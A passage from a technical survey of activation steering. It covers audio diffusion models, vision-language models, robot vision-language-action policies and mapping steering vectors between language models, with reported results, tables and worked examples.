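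This is compatible with the 12.2% that averaging recovered for Meral and colleagues. Baek and colleagues contrasted successes with failures rather than a tuned model with an untuned one. They also chose which tokens to edit for each prompt, so the edit carried prompt-specific information that a constant applied to every token lacks.

### Steering music generators

Audio diffusion models generate a sequence of time frames instead of a grid of patches. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) studied three models that receive text through cross-attention, one U-Net and two transformers. They generated music from one prompt while giving a single layer the keys and values from a second prompt, which might replace "male vocal" with "female vocal". In Ace-Step, one of the transformers, layers 7 and 8 of 24 had most of the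 effect on vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genre. The other two models also had a few influential layers.

Steering only those layers worked better than steering all of them. Staniszewski and colleagues scored each method by how much of a concept it introduced for a given amount of change to the original track, averaged over nine concepts. In Ace-Step, mean-difference vectors scored 0.075 when applied at all layers and 0.104 at layers 7 and 8 alone. Sparse-autoencoder features at those two layers scored 0.118. The best method that didn't steer activations, a trained weight update, scored 0.086. With a second measure of similarity to the concept, the features' lead over the weight update was negligible (0.070 against 0.067). Listeners who judged how well the concept had been added without disrupting the track preferred the two-layer version of mean-difference steering in 47% of comparisons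 and the all-layer version in 15%.

They edited only the guidance pass with the prompt. Steering both passes with separate vectors cost twice as much and gave no significant improvement.

AUSteer, a method from language models, had to change before it worked at all. It selects the coordinates whose values most consistently rise or fall with a concept, gives each a score β, and multiplies the activation:

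h′ = h × (1 + αβ), coordinate by coordinate

This form produced no gain in preliminary experiments on Ace-Step. Staniszewski and colleagues then added the same scores as a vector, h′ = h + αβ, which worked better for every concept. For the concept of rap rather than sung vocals, the score rose from −0.008 to 0.219.

They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that the size and sign of a multiplicative edit depend on the current activation, as in the Mamba experiments. Addition moves values of 2, 0 and −2 in the same direction, whereas multiplication pushes 2 and −2 in opposite directions and leaves 0 unchanged, so it can't introduce a concept that isn't already present.

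AUSteer's choice of layers also transferred poorly. For piano, only 2.4% of the coordinates it selected were in layers 7 and 8, and more than half were in layer 22. Restricting AUSteer to layers 7 and 8 doubled its piano score, from 0.049 to 0.102. For tempo and guitar type, where at least about half of its coordinates were in those two layers, steering all layers worked better.

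## Vision-language models and vectors taken from text

Vision-language models take pictures as input instead of producing them. The picture and the question share one residual stream, so an experimenter can compute a steering vector from sentences and add it at the positions that hold the picture. This would save effort, because it is much easier to write two sentences that differ only in "happy" and "sad" than to produce two photographs that differ only in that respect.

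### From the image encoder to the residual stream

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the image encoder's outputs for the patches of a picture as v₁, v₂, and so on. The projector converts each one to the length that the language model uses, pᵢ = proj(vᵢ), and the language model processes the single sequence

p₁, p₂, …, e₁, e₂, …

where the e's are the embeddings of the tokens in the question. In the simplest version, developers train only the projector and leave the encoder and the language model as they were.

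An experimenter can add a vector before the projector, at the image tokens after it, or at the text tokens. A text vector doesn't fit before the projector, where activations usually have a different length and their coordinates have different meanings. There may not even be an equivalent. If the projector multiplies by a matrix W, adding u before it changes the image token by Wu:

W(v + u) = Wv + Wu

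Suppose the projector W turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b). No vector u added before the projector can produce the text vector (0, 0, 1), because the third coordinate always equals the sum of the first two. If the projector has nonlinear layers, adding the same u also changes different patches in different ways. It is therefore natural to add a text vector after the projector. Using one in a separate image network requires a learned map.

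### Shared directions in separate regions

The main reason to expect a text vector to work on images is that the projector learns to fit images to an existing language model. Krojer and colleagues compared image-token activations with text activations from about three million captions. Across 15 vision-language models, the closest text activations included a word related to the image for 68% of image tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* found that in LLaVA 1.5, images and text about the same class of object activated overlapping features for most of the classes examined.

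How well image tokens match text activations depends on the layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text activations from its middle layers more than they resemble word embeddings. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, trained only a linear projector between a frozen encoder and a frozen Gemma-2 model. They found that image tokens matched the language model's sparse-autoencoder features only from about layer 18 of 26 onward. Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens with text features from the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues allowed a match with any layer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that a text vector from an early layer will fit poorly at the image tokens of that layer.

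Evidence also suggests that vision-language models process image and text tokens differently. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same tasks as text and as images, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. Only 18% of the important components (attention heads and individual neurons) were the same for both versions. Almost none were shared at the positions that held the list or the picture, and swapping the two sets of components there hurt performance. The components at the question and answer positions were interchangeable, which suggests that text vectors should transfer more easily there than at image tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image-token activations barely change from layer to layer, whereas text activations change sharply.

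Image and text activations also occupy separate regions, but this alone doesn't prevent transfer. Suppose a happy sentence has activation (5, 0, 1) and a sad sentence (5, 0, −1), while a happy image has (0, 5, 1) and a sad image (0, 5, −1). The happy image is 2 units from the sad image and about 7 from the happy sentence. Subtracting sad from happy gives (0, 0, 2) for both sentences and images, because subtracting within each modality cancels the offset between the regions.

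In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, which generates both text and images with the same weights. The model's average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to its average for sad images than to its average for happy sentences. Even so, the mean-difference vectors (happy minus sad) for text and for images had a cosine similarity of 0.47.

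A vector from the original text-only model may also transfer less well because multimodal training may have changed the language model's weights. The effect on text directions may be small. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors from InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, two separately trained vision-language models with related language backbones. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was 0.93 for those derived from text and 0.71 for those derived from images.

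### Text vectors and visual questions

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only models and added them to the vision-language models built on them. In a first demonstration, they gave PaliGemma2-10B an image of a yellow-orange square and added a sparse-autoencoder feature for "red" from Gemma-2-9B at the image tokens. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour word changed to "orange" and then to "red".

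The main experiments aimed to improve accuracy. For each of four concepts, including spatial relations and counting, the researchers wrote 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". They then computed a mean-difference vector between the marked words and other words in the same sentences.

The spatial vector thus represents what relation words have in common and doesn't favour "left" over "right". A second vector was the average of the directions of relevant sparse-autoencoder features, and a third came from a linear probe. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of questions about images, then tested the vector on 150 others. The prompting baseline was the best of 30 generated instructions, chosen the same way.

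The table shows accuracy in percent for the mean-difference vectors.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Prompting | Vector at text tokens | Vector at image tokens | Vector at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, relations | 76.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, relations | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, relations | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
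| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

The largest gain on relations was 7.3 points, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. The largest gain on counting was 3.3 points, or five more correct answers. The paper's abstract attributes the counting gain to the mean-difference vector, but in the results it came from the sparse-autoencoder vector, and the mean-difference vector gained at most 2.7 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

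Most of the improvement on relations came from adding the vector at text tokens. Adding it only at image tokens gained 2.7 and 3.3 points in two models and lost 0.7 in the third. In Idefics3, tokens attend only to earlier ones and the image comes before the question, so a vector added at the question can't change how the model processes the image, only how it uses the result. PaliGemma2 lets image and question tokens attend to each other, so the vector could also affect how it processes the image. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that text vectors still work after multimodal training than that they work on images.

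Gan and colleagues also tested the vectors on five other datasets without searching again for a layer and strength, although they used a few questions from each to choose whether to steer text or image tokens. Mean-difference vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, sparse-autoencoder vectors by 6.0, probe vectors by 3.9 and prompting by 1.0. Mean-difference vectors helped most on CLEVR, a test of counting simple rendered shapes, where they raised Idefics3's accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, their average gain falls to about 4.5 points.

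The jump on CLEVR may not reflect better counting, because something else, such as the form of Idefics3's answers, may have lowered its unsteered score. Without steering, the model scored higher on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the test, than on CLEVR. The vectors also did not always help on two sets of photographs of household objects. The mean-difference vector changed accuracy by 0.3 points or less in three of six comparisons, and the probe vector lowered it by 3.1 points in one.

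Prompting did much worse relative to steering here than in the AxBench comparison on text, but the two comparisons measure different things. In AxBench, a model had to express a concept, which is easy to request in words. Here, it had to find the right answer, and an instruction such as "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other" gives it little help in doing so.

Gan and colleagues report no results for random vectors tuned with the same search over layers and strengths, so part of the gain could come from tuning. Vectors for other concepts also helped in some cases. For example, a vector for attributes such as colour improved accuracy on spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B.

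### Emotion vectors from stories and from faces

Xing and colleagues compared text and image vectors more directly, in three vision-language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They took both kinds of vector from the vision-language model itself, so changes to the backbone's weights do not affect the comparison. For each of six emotions, they averaged activations over stories about a character with that emotion to get the text vector, and over the image tokens of faces showing it to get the image vector. They then subtracted the average across all six emotions, removed the main directions along which neutral examples vary, and scaled each vector to length 1.

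The researchers added each vector at every image token, about two-thirds of the way through the model, scaled to half the average length of an activation there. They asked the model how the person in a photograph felt, began its answer with "They feel", and measured how much the log-probability of the injected emotion rose. RAF-DB and AffectNet are collections of photographed faces.

| Model and photographs | Cosine, text and image vectors | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector |
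|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, RAF-DB | 0.24 | +6.07 | +5.34 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL, AffectNet | 0.25 | +4.77 | +4.96 | +0.19 |
| InternVL3.5, RAF-DB | 0.23 | +2.40 | +1.88 | +0.07 |
| InternVL3.5, AffectNet | 0.24 | +1.88 | +2.19 | +0.11 |
| Ministral-3, RAF-DB | 0.19 | +1.33 | +1.25 | +0.05 |
| Ministral-3, AffectNet | 0.20 | +1.20 | +1.29 | +0.02 |

The text vectors worked about as well as the image vectors. They were better on RAF-DB and slightly worse on AffectNet in all three models. Adding them also lowered the average log-probability of the other five emotions, and subtracting them reversed both effects.

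In Qwen3-VL, increases of 4.77 and 6.07 multiply the probability by roughly 120 and 430. The test used photographs that the models had classified correctly, so the injected emotion was usually a wrong answer with a very low starting probability, and it may remain unlikely even after a large increase. Steering with image vectors changed Qwen3-VL's predicted emotion for an average of 47% of RAF-DB photographs, and its predicted gender for only 2%. Disgust was especially hard to induce. On AffectNet, its image vector made "disgusted" the answer for fewer than 1% of photographs, compared with 14% to 60% for the other emotions.

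The best place to add an emotion vector differed from the best place to add a spatial-relation vector. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the injected emotion by 5.34 when added at the image tokens of RAF-DB photographs and by 2.50 when added at the question. One possible reason is that an emotion vector supplies the content of an answer, which belongs with the picture, whereas the spatial vector used by Gan and colleagues marks the type of question.

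### How a low cosine can go with a strong effect

A cosine of 0.24 is low, but it is much larger than chance would explain. Activations in these models have 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Even vectors from similar data don't match exactly. In Qwen3-VL, the emotion vectors from the two collections of faces had an average cosine of 0.65.

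The overlap still can't account for the whole effect. With t for the text vector, i for the image vector, and r for a direction perpendicular to i, all of length 1,

t = 0.24i + 0.97r

At half the average activation length, the first part is equivalent to adding i at a strength of 0.12. On RAF-DB, adding the image vector at a strength of 0.1 raised the log-probability by 1.85, so this part should contribute roughly 2.2. The text vector raised the log-probability by 6.07 in total, so if the two contributions roughly add up, most of the effect came from r.

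A direction perpendicular to the image vector can still change the answer if both vectors contain a component that later layers use, along with others that they ignore. Suppose the answer depends only on the first of three coordinates, and the vectors are

t = (0.5, 0.87, 0) and i = (0.5, 0, 0.87)

Both vectors have a length of about 1 and change the answer equally, but their cosine is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second coordinate might reflect how stories convey an emotion, and the third how faces show it.

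Xing and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. They aligned the three models' activations, averaged the emotion vectors from all the text and image sources, and took the subspace spanned by the differences between emotions. Individual vectors had an average cosine of about 0.6 with their own projections onto this subspace. When they split Qwen3-VL's vectors, the part inside the subspace steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the part outside had very little effect. If a text vector and an image vector each have a component of length 0.6 in the same direction and nothing else in common, their cosine is 0.36. The measured cosines between text and image vectors ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 in the three models.

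Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, including parts that don't affect the behaviour, so a low value is a poor reason to reject a text vector without testing it. Zeng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.38) between the cosine similarity of text and image vectors and how well the vectors transferred.

### Where text vectors fail or image vectors do better

Zeng and colleagues tested eight concepts in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. They computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. A language model judged whether steering had moved the output towards the concept. They divided the transferred vector's score, averaged over a range of strengths, by the score of the vector from the same kind of data. A ratio of 1 means the two vectors worked equally well.

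In UniAR, image vectors steered images better than text vectors did. The ratio of text-vector to image-vector performance averaged 0.84 when the text vectors were applied at the middle layers. Text vectors did better in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with ratios of 1.10 and 1.20, but this is little evidence of their quality because the image vectors in those models were weak. The models may differ because UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, whereas the image tokens in Emu3.5 and Liquid encode pixels.

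Text vectors failed for left versus right, with an average ratio of 0.08 on images. Image vectors clearly did better in UniAR, where they had moderate success. The text vector barely steered text either, so the problem may be the vector itself rather than the transfer. The method also suits this concept badly, because Zeng and colleagues averaged image activations over all positions, which discards most of the layout, and added the same vector to every generated image token. Gan and colleagues found gains on spatial relations, but their vector didn't distinguish left from right, so their finding doesn't contradict this result.

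Transfer from images to text was weaker overall, with an average ratio of 0.68 compared with 1.04 from text to images. For object size, the ratio was only 0.32. A camera-angle vector computed from images changed the viewpoint of UniAR's pictures but never changed a predicted word. Some vectors had unexpected effects in the other modality. A vector for formal language made the clothes of people in pictures more formal, and a vector for low image resolution made text shorter and less certain.

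Even vectors computed from images steer ordinary vision-language models better for some kinds of concept than others. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference vectors from 100 image pairs per concept and added them to six models. At the best layer, the model named the intended concept in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. The study did not test text vectors. Because emotions were the easiest to steer, the close match between text and image vectors that Xing and colleagues found may not extend to styles or abstract concepts.

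## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Most of the robot policies studied so far are vision-language-action models. Developers build them by training a pretrained vision-language model on robot demonstrations until it turns camera images and an instruction, such as "place penguin in basket", into motor commands. A robot policy makes a long series of movements, each based on a new camera image that shows the result of the last one. A steering vector therefore acts again at every step, whereas an emotion vector changes one answer about one photograph.

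### Two routes from words to movements

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs movements as tokens. Its developers reassigned rarely used vocabulary entries to motor commands. π0-FAST, from Physical Intelligence, also uses action tokens. These models compute the scores of words and movements from the same residual stream, so a vector that promotes the word "up" may also promote upward movements if training has linked the two.

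π0, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T instead add a separate network called an action expert, which generates movements much as a diffusion model generates images. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe its training, known as flow matching. It mixes a demonstrated sequence of movements x₁ with random noise x₀,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and the expert learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. To act, it starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity to a short sequence of movements. The expert has its own residual stream and receives the instruction only by attending to the vision-language backbone. A word direction from the backbone therefore has no defined meaning inside the expert. It can affect the movement only if the expert attends to the activations it changes.

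Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in recorded demonstrations and traced the effects through the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Swapping direction words such as "left" and "right" strongly affected the experts, while substituting synonyms had little effect. They measured errors in the predicted movements, not task success, and edited the instructions instead of adding steering vectors.

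### Neurons labelled with words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used individual neurons for steering. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block that computes

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Comparing wᵢ with the vocabulary shows which tokens the neuron promotes. One neuron in π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong". In a sample of ten neurons per layer, such patterns were about as common after robot training as before it, although the trained model outputs only action tokens.

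The researchers steer the policy by choosing a group of neurons whose tokens match a concept and setting all their activations to the same value α. This is feature clamping applied to neurons instead of sparse-autoencoder features.

One study tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation, with ten attempts per task in each setting. The researchers hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons for "fast" and "slow" and tried values of α from 2 to 20. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, though the size of the effect ranged from negligible to large. This comparison doesn't show how much either group changed the robot's movement relative to the unedited policy.

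For "up", they selected neurons automatically by token similarity. The average displacement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with those from the later half and 0.007 with those from the earlier half. In language models, steering usually works best in the middle layers. Late layers may work better here because they are closest to the choice of action token.

The physical tests used a UR5 arm and π0-FAST, so they don't show that the method works with flow matching. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at three heights, and separately on 120 demonstrations of carrying a toy seal at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then set the activations of six neurons to 10 and recorded ten attempts per condition.

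Steering with "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering with "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements per step. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast. Steering with six random neurons also had little effect, though only one random set was tested. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited policy's movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so the steered policy never had to act on the results of its own slower movements.

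### Small errors and the strength of the edit

If an edit raises the gripper by an unwanted millimetre at every step, the gripper will be 10 centimetres too high after 100 steps unless the policy corrects the error. The policy must do so while the edit is still active, using camera images that may look unlike any demonstration. A language model's earlier output also feeds into its later steps, but it can continue after an odd word, whereas a robot may be unable to recover a mug it has dropped.

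Even an edit meant to change nothing can make a robot fail. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, without changing any feature. Success fell to zero at every layer except the last. They attribute this to small reconstruction errors leading the model to choose the wrong action tokens.

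Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how neuron steering affects task success. They compared fixed values of α with two controllers that adjust it as the robot moves. One is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering:

αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5 (e₀ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the gap between the target height or speed and the measured one, and the controller keeps αₜ between 0 and 20. The other controller is a small network trained by reinforcement learning, separately for each task, with rewards for both steering and success. The table averages the speed results for OpenVLA over four sets of LIBERO tasks. The third column shows how far the gripper's speed exceeded 20 cm/s when it was above that threshold.

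| Steering for speed | Average speed (cm/s) | Excess over 20 cm/s | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 3.0 | 71.4% |
| Fixed, α = 5 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Fixed, α = 10 | 14.1 | 3.0 | 57.9% |
| Fixed, α = 20 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 3.0 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 3.0 | 76.1% |

The strongest fixed edit made fast movements faster but lowered the average speed, and the robot almost never completed its task. When Babu and colleagues steered for height, the same setting reduced success to 27.4%, and the gripper's average height fell slightly in all four sets of tasks. Strong steering on LIBERO thus disrupted the policy more than it produced the intended motion.

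The controllers preserved success but barely changed speed or height. The learned controller's higher success rate probably comes from its training, which rewarded success directly. The choice of neurons may have weakened the steering. The researchers selected ten neurons using six direction words, including opposites such as "up" and "down", and the PID controller sets all ten to the same value.

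Feedback did better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another collection, BridgeData V2. A fixed α of 20 raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s but cut success from 40% to 14.9%. The learned controller reached 21.4 cm/s with 48.9% success, so it achieved about half of the speed increase without lowering the success rate.

### Choosing when to steer

In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted both the timing and strength of an edit. For each task, they recorded 24 attempts, labelled each as a success or a failure, and selected the sparse-autoencoder feature whose rises and falls best separated the two groups. During a new attempt, the method compares the feature's recent pattern with these records. It edits the activation only when it has enough evidence and the pattern resembles the failures more than the successes. It then chooses the strength, positive or negative,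 that should bring the pattern closest to the successful ones.

In π0.5, steering with a timing rule and an adjusted strength raised average success on nine simulated tasks from 69.0% to 77.7%. Keeping the timing rule but fixing the strength at 1 reached 75.8%, so most of the gain did not require adjusting the strength. Timing mattered more than adjusting the strength. On another set of tasks, the full method raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%, but steering without the timing rule lowered it to 22.4%. Waiting a fixed 10 or 20 steps before steering gave just under 25%.

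On three tasks with a physical robot, success rose from 31.1% to 52.2% across 90 attempts. The main results don't include a control that steers a random feature with the same timing rule, so some of the improvement could come from simply disturbing an attempt that was already failing.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tests steering on a navigation policy that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it moves. In unfamiliar visual conditions, the policy did so only 3% of the time. A mean-difference vector raised the rate to between 20% and 100%, while random vectors left it at 3% or less. In the real-world trials, a human operator decided when to steer, applying the vector after seeing the unedited policy fail.

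### Information that probes can read

Changing a robot's goal is a different problem from changing the height or speed of its movement, because a policy can encode its instruction without following it. Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all of them simulated. A linear probe identified the type of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the instruction told π0.5 not to do the task, it still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts.

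The policies relied on the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal unclear. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects suggested the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on more ambiguous ones. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

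To locate the problem, Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot attempted another. In π0.5, the robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the new one in 99.6% of the cases their measure could distinguish. The rate was 52.1% in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5. On a physical arm with π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task in 44 of 52 attempts, compared with 1 of 48 for random directions of the same size. When the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts.

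They conclude that the expert's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, which could explain why these policies often fail when an object is slightly out of place. But the experiment replaced activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, at every action position and every step. This is close to playing back recorded movements, much like editing the Sokoban channels that hold the next action. Without the inserted activations, the policy went to the displaced object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also describes a policy that chose the wrong object but followed it when it was displaced. A policy can therefore choose the wrong goal even when it uses current visual information to guide its movements.

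Goals may be easier to steer in the backbone. Grant and colleagues restored the right goal without an instruction in four of the five models by editing activations at the instruction's token positions. The exception was a version of OpenVLA that has no separate action expert. Random edits did not restore the goal.

Information about task progress appears harder to use for steering. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a linear probe on π0.5's activations could predict how much of a task remained, but adding the probe's direction did not steer the policy. This may be because the policy recomputes its progress from each new observation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the action expert of another policy, MolmoBot, infers the stage of a task from the arm's motion. When the researchers froze the arm as it reached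 for an object, the decoded stage shifted towards grasping. A vector that slows a robot could therefore also change which stage the policy infers.

### Successful and failed attempts

A natural way to make a robot succeed more often is to add the difference between its policy's mean activations in successful and failed attempts. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* tested such vectors in seven combinations of policy and benchmark, where they raised success rates by 0 to 10 percentage points. Sparse-autoencoder features raised them by 8 to 17 points. The paper's own method multiplies each activation by a matrix that preserves directions prominent in successes but not in failures, and weakens the rest. Its better variants raised success rates by 11 to 37 points.

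The paper's explanation is that successes and failures differ along several directions, so a single vector captures only part of the difference. Attempts can also fail for many unrelated reasons, and averaging mixes these together. The gains were largest for policies that the researchers had stopped training early so that the policies would fail often enough to study.

Researchers also disagree about where to steer. COAST edits the action expert, on the view that the backbone represents the task correctly but the expert doesn't make use of that information. Zhou and colleagues achieved 52.2% success on the physical robot by steering the backbone, compared with 33.3% by steering the expert. In the same test, a version of COAST that used only successful attempts reduced success from 31.1% to 21.1%.

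### World action models

World action models predict future camera images as well as robot movements, usually with a diffusion transformer adapted from video generation. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, tried to make three of these models robust to a shifted camera, a displaced gripper or noisy images. Their mean-difference vector is the mean activation on normal inputs minus the mean on disturbed ones, so adding it should move the activation back towards normal.

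They compared steering at a fixed strength with steering by a feedback controller. At each layer, the controller measures how far the activation is from a target value along the vector and corrects the difference, with a penalty for large edits. The PID controller, by contrast, responds to the robot's height or speed. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar idea in ordinary vision-language-action models, making the smallest edit that brings a linear probe's output into a chosen range.

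| Model and disturbance | Unsteered success | Fixed strength | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
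| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Most of these averages have a standard error of about four or five points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large gains on noisy images in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT are clear, and a fixed vector was enough to produce them. A mean-difference vector suits the contrast between clean and noisy images well, because the paired inputs show the same scene with and without noise, while successful and failed attempts differ in many ways. In LingBot-VA, the fixed vector made performance on noisy images much worse, and feedback avoided most of that drop.

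Hong and colleagues could partly predict these results from the activations. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and tested how well a flat plane separated normal inputs from disturbed ones. The plane separated them well for many tasks in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but poorly in LingBot-VA, and better separation went with larger gains from steering. For Cosmos-Policy, the researchers had grouped tasks with similar activations so that a vector from one task would suit the others. They found no such groups in LingBot-VA's activations, so they reused the Cosmos-Policy groups, which somewhat disadvantages LingBot-VA in the comparison.

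## Moving steering vectors between language models through learned maps

Vectors from SDXL-Turbo also steered SDXL, a closely related image generator. To move a vector between separately trained language models, researchers first have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. If a simple map works, a vector found in a small model can steer a much larger one, and the two models probably encode the concept in similar ways.

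### From paired activations to a steered model

The model that supplies the vector is the source, and the model that receives it is the target. Researchers run both on the same texts, which need no labels, and record the activations. If the models split text into the same tokens, their activations match up token by token. Otherwise, researchers can compare activations only at the last token of each text, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

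Researchers also have to decide which layers to pair. Many studies pair layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each network. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated most strongly with that layer's activations.

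The usual map is affine, meaning a matrix M plus a constant offset b:

h(target) ≈ M h(source) + b

Ridge regression finds M and b by minimising the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty λ‖M‖², which keeps M small wherever the data don't determine it. The experimenter applies the map to the steering vector, scales the result to length 1 and chooses a strength that suits the target model. In the models Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a strength that is far too large for one model may have almost no effect on another.

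The last step is to compare the result with the target's own vector and with random vectors. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) express this comparison as the recovery

R = (E(transferred) − E(none)) / (E(own) − E(none))

where E is the measured behaviour. If the unsteered model shows a behaviour 10% of the time, its own vector raises this to 50% and the transferred vector raises it to 40%, the recovery is 75%. A random vector should give roughly zero.

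### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

Suppose an edit moves the source's activation from h to h + δ. The mapped activation then moves by

(M(h + δ) + b) − (Mh + b) = Mδ

A steering vector is a difference of activations, so it goes through the matrix and the offset cancels.

A probe turns an activation into a score, w · h. To apply the source's probe to a target activation g, one has to translate g back into the source's space. This takes a reverse map, h ≈ Ng + c, which researchers fit separately. The score becomes

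w · h ≈ w · (Ng + c) = (Nᵀw) · g + w · c

The probe's direction in the target is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w · c shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order.

For example, suppose the map turns a source activation (x, y) into (2x, y + 10, x + y), so b = (0, 10, 0). A cheerful text has the source activation (3, 1) and a gloomy one has (1, 1), so the steering vector is (2, 0). The map sends the two activations to (6, 11, 4) and (2, 11, 2). Their difference is (4, 0, 2), the same vector we get by multiplying (2, 0) by M.

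The probe w = (1, −1) gives the source activations (3, 4) and (1, 1) scores of −1 and 0. In the target, these activations become (6, 14, 7) and (2, 11, 2). If the reverse map turns (p, q, r) into (p/2, q − 10), the probe becomes (0.5, −1, 0) with a constant of 10 added, and the scores are still −1 and 0. Sending the probe through M instead would give (2, −1, 0) and scores of −2 and −7, which reverses the order. Sadeghi and Becker report that steering vectors and probes each transfer well only under their own rule. The two rules give the same result if the map is a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is also its inverse.

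*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes the offset in its formula for the mapped steering vector, which is Mv + b in the notation used here. In the example, this formula would give (4, 10, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the correct vector. It would also push every transferred vector towards b, whatever the vector's meaning. The paper's transferred vectors still had recognisable effects, so perhaps the offset was small compared with Mv, or the experiments left it out.

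### Small and large models of one family

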